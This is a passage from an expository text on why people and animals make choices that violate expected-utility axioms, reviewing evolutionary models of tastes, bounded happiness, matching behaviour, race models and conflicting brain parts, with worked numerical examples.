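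This calculation treats her noise as fixed. If she could remove it with a second's thought, she would do better to remove it when the stakes were high. To show that a bias is an optimal response to the effort of computing, an experimenter would also have to measure how much effort greater precision requires and compare that effort with the gain. Neither the mirror experiments nor the studies of cognitive uncertainty described here did this.

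Bernheim and colleagues found a common-ratio effect of 19 points when people rated their confidence at 50 or more out of 100. When people rated it lower, the effect reversed, to −15 points. If the difficulty of choosing caused the effect, we would expect unsure people to show it more strongly.

But confidence is hard to interpret. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they had been unsure about risky choices, in half the cases the main reason they gave was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the answers that gave this as the main reason, people said that the risk made it hard to tell which option was best, not merely that the payment was unpredictable.

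Sorting the choices by confidence may explain some of the reversal. People reported less confidence when they took the gamble, especially when the alternative was a sure sum, so many of those gambles end up in the low-confidence group. That would make the common-ratio effect look smaller there, or even reversed, whatever its cause. Enke and Graeber also accept that low confidence doesn't by itself prove that a choice was a mistake.

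### Simple and complex minds

Even if consistency takes a lot of computing power, animals with simple nervous systems may be no less consistent than people. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that simpler minds can satisfy the axioms more easily because they represent less of the context of a choice. A dinner guest may refuse the last slice of cake but take one when two are left, because taking the last slice looks greedy. The extra slice makes her more likely to eat cake, which violates regularity if we describe the options only as cake and no cake. A wasp would take the cake in both cases because it doesn't consider whether it looks greedy.

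On this view, some human inconsistency comes from greater mental capacity rather than a lack of it. The guest can recognise a social meaning that the wasp can't, and the inconsistency disappears if we include that meaning in the description of the options.

Added options changed the preferences of both the worms and the slime moulds, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that simple minds are more consistent. An organism doesn't have to represent context to be affected by it. Ignoring context can require extra neurons, such as separate ones for each odour, so a worm might be inconsistent because it has too few neurons, and a person because she notices more of the context.

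We can't infer from either pattern how much energy or time, or how many neurons, an animal needs to choose consistently. The mice passed the consistency tests on an easier task than the worms and slime moulds did, so the difference in tasks could explain the results just as well as the difference in brains. A fairer test would vary capacity within one species and keep the task the same. The comparison of single ants with colonies comes close, but a colony chooses consistently by dividing the evaluation among its ants, so its success doesn't show that larger brains would make individual ants consistent.

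Oprea also found that people who did worse on a short reasoning test showed more apparent probability weighting and loss aversion. He cites other studies that link departures from expected value to lower cognitive ability and to mental distraction. These findings suggest that limited cognitive capacity affects people's choices between lotteries. They are weaker evidence that it causes violations of the axioms, because people may depart from expected value out of caution, which violates none of them.

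## Which departures come from the way selection builds preferences?

Some violations may reflect limits on what natural selection can build into an animal, however much brainpower it has. Selection works by keeping mutations that happen to help. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue in *Information, evolution and utility* that this process can easily strengthen a sexual urge or a liking for symmetrical mates. It is much less likely to produce an animal that knows a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth, and how that chance varies with the partner's age and health. They therefore assume that animals understand their world only roughly, and they work out which tastes would best make up for it.

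### Tastes that correct mistakes

In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It sees a rough signal of each probability and turns the signals into estimates, but it must use the same rule for every signal, even if some signals are far more reliable than others. Let δ be its estimate of p minus its estimate of q. Surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1, and selection can also attach a utility y to the act of eating. The animal eats when

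y + δ > 0.

If its estimates were always right, the best y would be 0, and the animal would eat only because it understood that eating helped it to reproduce. Otherwise, the best y satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0.

This means that the animal should be indifferent exactly when eating has no real advantage on average, given what it has perceived.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal of q is a random number between 0 and 1. When the animal judges the two probabilities to be equal, eating is actually better by 1/6 on average, and the best y is 1/3. An animal without this taste for eating succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an animal with it. An animal that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste makes up almost half of the shortfall from not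 knowing q.

A better rule for reading the signals would not help an animal without the taste. Under any rule that gives a higher estimate for a stronger signal, such an animal eats whenever its signal of p is stronger than its signal of q.

The size of the best correction depends on the animal's errors when it is almost indifferent, because a slightly stronger taste changes only those choices. Suppose the true advantage of eating averages a + bδ, where a and b are positive. The best y is then a/b, which grows as b falls and the animal's estimates become less informative. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can resist blinking for only a few seconds, and they are unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

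None of this violates the expected-utility axioms. The animal maximises the average of a utility function that happens to include the pleasure of eating.

### Cashews in the pantry and on the table

In the model, inconsistency arises when an animal's errors differ between situations. Samuelson and Swinkels compare eating a steak already at hand with hunting for one. Suppose hunting conditions changed quickly during human evolution, in ways people could observe, while the risk of famine stayed much the same. Then a hunter who thinks a trip is too dangerous is probably right, but someone who thinks food is plentiful enough to pass up a steak may well be wrong, because a famine can follow many good years.

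Ideally, selection would attach one utility to hunted steak and a higher one to steak at hand. But the ways of getting food are too many and change too fast for each to have its own utility, so the model allows only one y for both. It also allows a utility z for leaving a steak uneaten when the person can see or smell it. The person goes hunting when y + δ > 0, but eats a steak at hand when

y − z + δ > 0.

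If the best correction is 0.1 for hunting and 0.3 for steak at hand, no single y can provide both, but setting y to 0.1 and z to −0.2 does. Eating a steak is then moderately pleasant and leaving one uneaten is unpleasant, but a person who stays at home instead of hunting has no steak to leave uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that z should be 0 only if both situations need the same correction, which would be a coincidence.

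People who can ignore cashews in the pantry struggle to leave them alone once a bowl is on the coffee table. Suppose a host gets a utility of 3 from saving her appetite for dinner and 2 from eating cashews, but loses 2 if she leaves a bowl in front of her untouched. When the cashews are in the pantry, she leaves them there, because 3 is more than 2. When they are on the table, she eats them, because eating gives her 2 and abstaining gives her only 3 − 2 = 1. She is happiest if someone removes the bowl (3), less happy if she eats from it (2), and least happy if it stays and she leaves it untouched (1).

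By paying to have the bowl taken away, the host breaks the condition that an option nobody has to take can't make a chooser worse off. If only what she eats matters to her, she should never pay for this. In the model, when several foods are in sight, choosing one spares her the discomfort of leaving it. She therefore compares the foods by adding the pleasure of each to the discomfort it would cause if left. If those amounts are fixed, the foods always rank the same way, so the model can't explain the worms' cycle or their response to a third odour. The host's inconsistency is between what she plans and what she does. It also disappears if we count the sight of an untouched bowl as part of the outcome.

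An experimenter could test whether sight matters by putting the same food behind a clear or an opaque cover, while keeping the food equally close and equally certain to be there. That would show whether visible food is more tempting, but not why. A more demanding test would compare two populations of one species, raised in identical conditions, whose ancestors faced different risks of famine. Visible food should be harder to resist for the population whose ancestors could predict famine less well. But Samuelson and Swinkels warn that poorer information doesn't always call for a stronger effect, so the model could fit many results after the fact.

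Samuelson and Swinkels's explanation relies partly on the drawbacks of extra cognitive power, including the energy the human brain uses, the danger of giving birth to large-headed infants and the length of childhood. Their main constraint, though, is the difficulty of getting enough knowledge into a brain. They estimate that a summary of what is now known about nutrition would fill thousands of pages, compared with a couple of dozen for basic grammar. Even if neurons used no energy, random mutations would be unlikely to wire that knowledge into a brain, and no animal lives long enough to learn by trial and error how each nutrient affects its births.

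### Pleasure with a limited range

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker instead started from limits on what an animal can feel. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), they treat happiness as a tool for comparing actions. A forager decides where to look for fruit, finds an amount y, and feels happiness V(y). It prefers places with higher expected happiness, subject to two limits. Happiness must lie between 0 and 1, because a finite brain can produce only so much pleasure. The forager also can't tell two places apart if their expected happiness differs by ε or less, so it picks at random among the places within ε of the best.

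Both limits matter. If happiness had no bounds, it could rise so steeply with the amount of fruit that even small differences felt large. If the forager could detect even the smallest difference, any V that rose with y would lead it to the best place.

Let e measure how good a place is, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let e_min be the worst place that the forager still confuses with the best. Selection favours the V that solves this problem:

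maximise e_min, subject to 0 ≤ V(y) ≤ 1,

where E[V | e_min] = E[V | 1] − ε.

To solve it, let f(y | e) be the probability density of finding the amount y at a place of quality e. The difference in expected happiness between the best place and a worse one is

∫ V(y) [f(y | 1) − f(y | e)] dy.

This is largest if V is 1 for every amount that is more likely at the best place and 0 for every amount that is more likely at the worse one. If luck follows a bell curve, the amounts more likely at the best place are all those above a single threshold, so happiness should jump from 0 to 1 at that threshold. As ε shrinks, the threshold approaches the average yield of the best place.

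Suppose the best place yields 10 fruits on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and ε is 0.1. If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 20 fruits, each extra fruit would add 0.05, and the forager would confuse the best place with any that averaged 8 or more. If happiness instead jumped just below 10 fruits, the forager would confuse the best place only with those that averaged about 9.5 or more.

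The jump in happiness helps only if the threshold is near the best available yield. If a good season raised the best yield to 20, a forager with a threshold near 10 would almost always be happy at a place that averaged 18, and couldn't tell it from the best. The threshold therefore has to change with conditions.

Rayo and Becker derive a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a jump if extreme happiness and unhappiness strain the body. The curve is still steepest around a reference point.

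### Habits and neighbours

The best reference point is a forecast of what a well-chosen action will yield. If conditions drift from day to day, the best forecast is yesterday's yield, so the forager gets used to its success. If neighbours share the same weather, their average yield today shows how much of the forager's own result was due to the weather. When both apply, the reference point is

own yield yesterday + neighbours' average today − neighbours' average yesterday.

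If a forager found 8 fruits yesterday when its neighbours averaged 10, and they average 12 today, it should be happy with 10. It gets used to its neighbours' success as well as its own. Once it always chooses well, its happiness depends only on luck.

A forager with foresight might spoil this arrangement by collecting less today to make tomorrow's target easier to reach. Rayo and Becker suggest that the forager may be unaware of its own habits, just as people tend to underestimate how much they will adapt. Alternatively, the reference point may follow the underlying conditions, which the forager can't change by collecting less.

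A forager that could detect every difference would satisfy the axioms, with V as its utility function, as long as its reference point stayed fixed. When the reference point moves, preferences can reverse. Suppose a forager must choose between 9 fruits for sure and an even chance of 12 or 2. A forager with a threshold of 8 takes the sure fruits, and one with a threshold of 10 takes the gamble, even if both are equally hungry. Efficient coding produces the same kind of inconsistency.

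Limited sensitivity violates two conditions even when the reference point doesn't move. Suppose three places have expected happiness of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, and ε is 0.06. The forager can't tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but it prefers the first to the third, so its indifference is not transitive. It can also violate regularity, because adding an option can make it choose an existing one more often. Offered one place at 0.45 and two at 0.40, it chooses each a third of the time. If we add a place at 0.50, it stops considering the two at 0.40 and chooses the place at 0.45 half the time.

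The model doesn't produce the common-ratio effect. A person would switch from $3,000 to the chance of $4,000 only if their threshold were at or below $3,000 in the first choice and above $3,000 in the second. But the second pair offers much worse prospects, so a threshold based on a forecast should fall. Limited sensitivity could at most make the person choose at random in the second pair. Rayo and Becker's solution also assumes that luck follows a bell-shaped distribution, which it doesn't in these lotteries.

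In some surveys, income beyond basic needs affects reported happiness mainly through comparison with others. That fits a moving reference point, but reports of happiness don't show whether people choose inconsistently. A better test would be to let birds forage under two regimes with the same average yield, one in which today's yield predicts tomorrow's and one in which it doesn't. The reference point should follow yesterday's yield only in the first regime. If the birds adapted equally in both, a simple contrast between recent and current meals would be a better explanation.

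Rayo and Becker's explanation explicitly depends on the resources a better reward system would need. They say that a wider range of pleasure would probably require more resources for the brain's reward centres, and finer sensitivity more energy. If either improvement needed no extra resources or energy, selection could keep making it until the moving reference point was no longer needed. They don't estimate how much more of either would be required.

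### Good rules in the wrong setting

A rule can also fail because the setting has changed. Houston and colleagues point out that several rules may do well in the environment where an animal evolved, while some do very badly in a laboratory. They illustrate this with the debate over the matching law, which holds that animals divide their responses among food sources in proportion to the food they get from each. If a bird that follows this law gets two-thirds of its food from one of two feeders, it gives that feeder two-thirds of its pecks, so both feeders yield the same amount of food per peck.

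Suppose a bird makes 60 pecks a minute, spread randomly over two feeders. The feeders refill at random, one twice a minute on average and the other once, and food stays in a feeder until the bird collects it. A bird that matches its pecks to the refill rates makes 40 pecks a minute at the first feeder and 20 at the second. It collects about 2.86 items a minute, the most that any division of its pecks can yield.

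Now suppose the second feeder instead pays out on one peck in ten, however often the bird uses it:

| | Pecks at refilling feeder | Pecks at other feeder | Food per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 18 | 42 | 6.0 |
| Best division | 4 | 56 | 6.9 |

The matching bird loses about 13% of its possible food because it compares average yields. At the refilling feeder, the first few pecks collect most of the food and further pecks add little, but the average doesn't show this. When both feeders refill, comparing averages does no harm because both averages are distorted in the same way. If most natural food sources refilled like this, a bird that compared averages would do as well as one that worked out what each extra peck would add, so selection would not favor one over the other.

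Matching doesn't in itself violate the axioms. The bird gets less food than it could, but its choices would be inconsistent only if it preferred 6.9 items to 6.0 when offered the totals directly.

Probability matching is the habit of guessing heads about as often as it comes up. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, call it "Herrnstein's Law", but that name usually refers to the matching law, which is different. They again explain probability matching by risks that a whole population shares. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, looked for an explanation in what brains can learn. They simulated the evolution of artificial animals whose fitness depended on predicting the next symbol in a repeating string of two symbols. The animals could learn the string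 when it was short relative to their neural capacity.

A habit of looking for patterns would be valuable in a world where events follow patterns, but it could lead to mistakes in a random one, where always guessing the more likely side does best. There, the ability to learn longer patterns could make choices worse.

### Options met one at a time

The biologist Alex Kacelnik and his colleagues have applied similar reasoning to starlings. A wild starling usually finds one food item at a time and has to decide whether to take it or keep looking, so it may have no special process for comparing items side by side. On this account, each item triggers the response it would have triggered alone, and the starling takes whichever item it responds to first.

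If this is right, the time a bird takes to accept each item alone should predict which item it chooses from a pair. The bird should also choose from a pair at least as quickly as it accepts either item alone, because the faster of the two responses decides the choice. If the bird compared the items, choosing should take longer, as it does for a lone ant choosing between two similar nests.

A race of this kind can't violate regularity if the responses are independent, since an extra competitor never raises another's chance of winning. It can produce a cycle, however. Suppose the response times are as follows:

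| Item | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| A | Always 3 seconds |
| B | 2 seconds in 60% of trials, 5 seconds in the rest |
| C | 1 second in 40% of trials, 4 seconds in the rest |

The starling chooses B over A 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and C over B 64% of the time. Real response times vary more smoothly, so such cycles are probably rare.

These explanations can hold even if consistency takes no extra resources. If a rule does as well as any other where an animal lives, selection won't favor a different one, even one that would do better in the laboratory and take no more resources. Resources matter only if the animal sometimes meets conditions like those in the laboratory and would need extra neurons or time to handle them.

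A critic can blame any violation on the strangeness of the laboratory. To prevent this, researchers would have to specify the rule in advance and show that the violation shrinks as the experiment becomes more natural. Houston and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have misjudged the best behaviour because they studied too simple a setting, as illustrated by the forager whose options come and go.

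### Brains with conflicting parts

Selection may also build a brain whose parts pursue different goals. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, found mathematically that under natural physiological limits, the best decision-making structure can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even if the whole structure serves a single purpose. Selection doesn't have to act on the parts separately to produce this conflict.

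A made-up example shows how limited capacity could have this effect. One part of an animal's brain controls whether it hides or feeds, and another controls whether it rests or keeps watch. Each part can evaluate only a change in the behaviour it controls.

| Behaviour | Fitness | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and rest | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hide and watch | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Feed and rest | 0 | 4 | 0 |
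| Feed and watch | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the animal starts out hiding and resting. If both parts pursue fitness, neither will change anything, because feeding without watching, or watching without feeding, lowers fitness from 1 to 0. But if the first part pursues only food and the second only safety, the first will start feeding and the second will then start watching, which brings the animal's fitness to 3. The parts remain in conflict, since the first would get more food if the animal stopped watching and the second would get more safety if it went back to hiding.

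A brain that could compare all four behaviours would reach the same result without conflict, so this explanation depends on the brain's limited capacity. Livnat and Pippenger showed that conflict can be optimal, but their result doesn't establish whether it is optimal in any real brain.

Conflict inside a brain also doesn't have to make behaviour inconsistent, since the animal in the table settles on the fittest behaviour. But it can. Suppose three parts of a brain rank three foods A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the animal follows the majority. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time, which violates transitivity. If the parts took equal turns in control instead, the animal would make each of these choices only two-thirds of the time, as with the monkey whose tastes shifted. An experimenter could tell the two apart by adding up the three choice frequencies, which would total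 3 under voting and 2 under turn-taking.

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) presents a more recent model that explicitly accounts for the computation needed to choose. An automatic system that needs little computation chooses first, and a deliberate system sometimes overrides it so that the best option is chosen often enough. Suppose the automatic system chooses in proportion to value, and the deliberate system takes over half the time and chooses the best option. With options worth 3 and 2, the person chooses the better one 80% of the time, four times as often as the other. Adding an option worth 1 lowers the two shares to 75% and about 17%, a ratio of 4.5. Under a simple rule of choosing in proportion to value, the ratio would not change. The order of the two options stays the same, and regularity holds.

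### One value signal or several?

Glimcher argues that brain recordings contradict the idea of competing "multiple selves". Much of his evidence comes from choices about time. Many people would take £10 today over £11 tomorrow, but £11 in 31 days over £10 in 30 days. These choices don't violate the four axioms as they apply to a single moment, but they mean that people may abandon today's plan when the time comes. The "multiple selves" explanation is that an impulsive part of the brain values only immediate rewards, while a patient part values later ones too.

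An early brain-imaging study seemed to support this. Two areas, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, responded to the value of immediate rewards but apparently not to that of delayed ones. Later experimenters offered larger delayed rewards and found that the same areas responded to those too. As the delay grew, the signal fell in the same way as the value implied by each person's choices, steeply at first and then more gradually. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys matched the monkeys' choices even more closely.

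Glimcher describes a similar result for people's tendency to give losses more weight than gains, though he notes one counter-example. Three reviews, together covering hundreds of studies, also support a single value signal. Glimcher thinks the inconsistency is in that signal.

This evidence counts against separate impulsive and patient systems, but Livnat and Pippenger's claim is broader. Conflicting parts could each contribute to a single signal, in which case the recordings would show the outcome of the conflict. Brain scans also average over very large numbers of neurons, so they could miss opposing groups within one area.

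Silencing one part would be a better test. If inconsistency comes from conflict between parts that are each consistent, an animal with only one part working should choose more consistently but have different priorities. If it comes from a single distorted value signal, the animal should stay inconsistent or become more erratic.

The worm experiments came close to this. AWA neurons normally outweigh the neurons that drive worms away from trimethylthiazole. In mutants without working AWA neurons, diacetyl no longer made the difference between approach and avoidance, so removing one side of the conflict removed the effect of context. But mutants that lacked only the diacetyl receptor also lost the effect, even though both sides still worked. Opposing neurons alone were therefore not enough to make the worms' choices depend on context.
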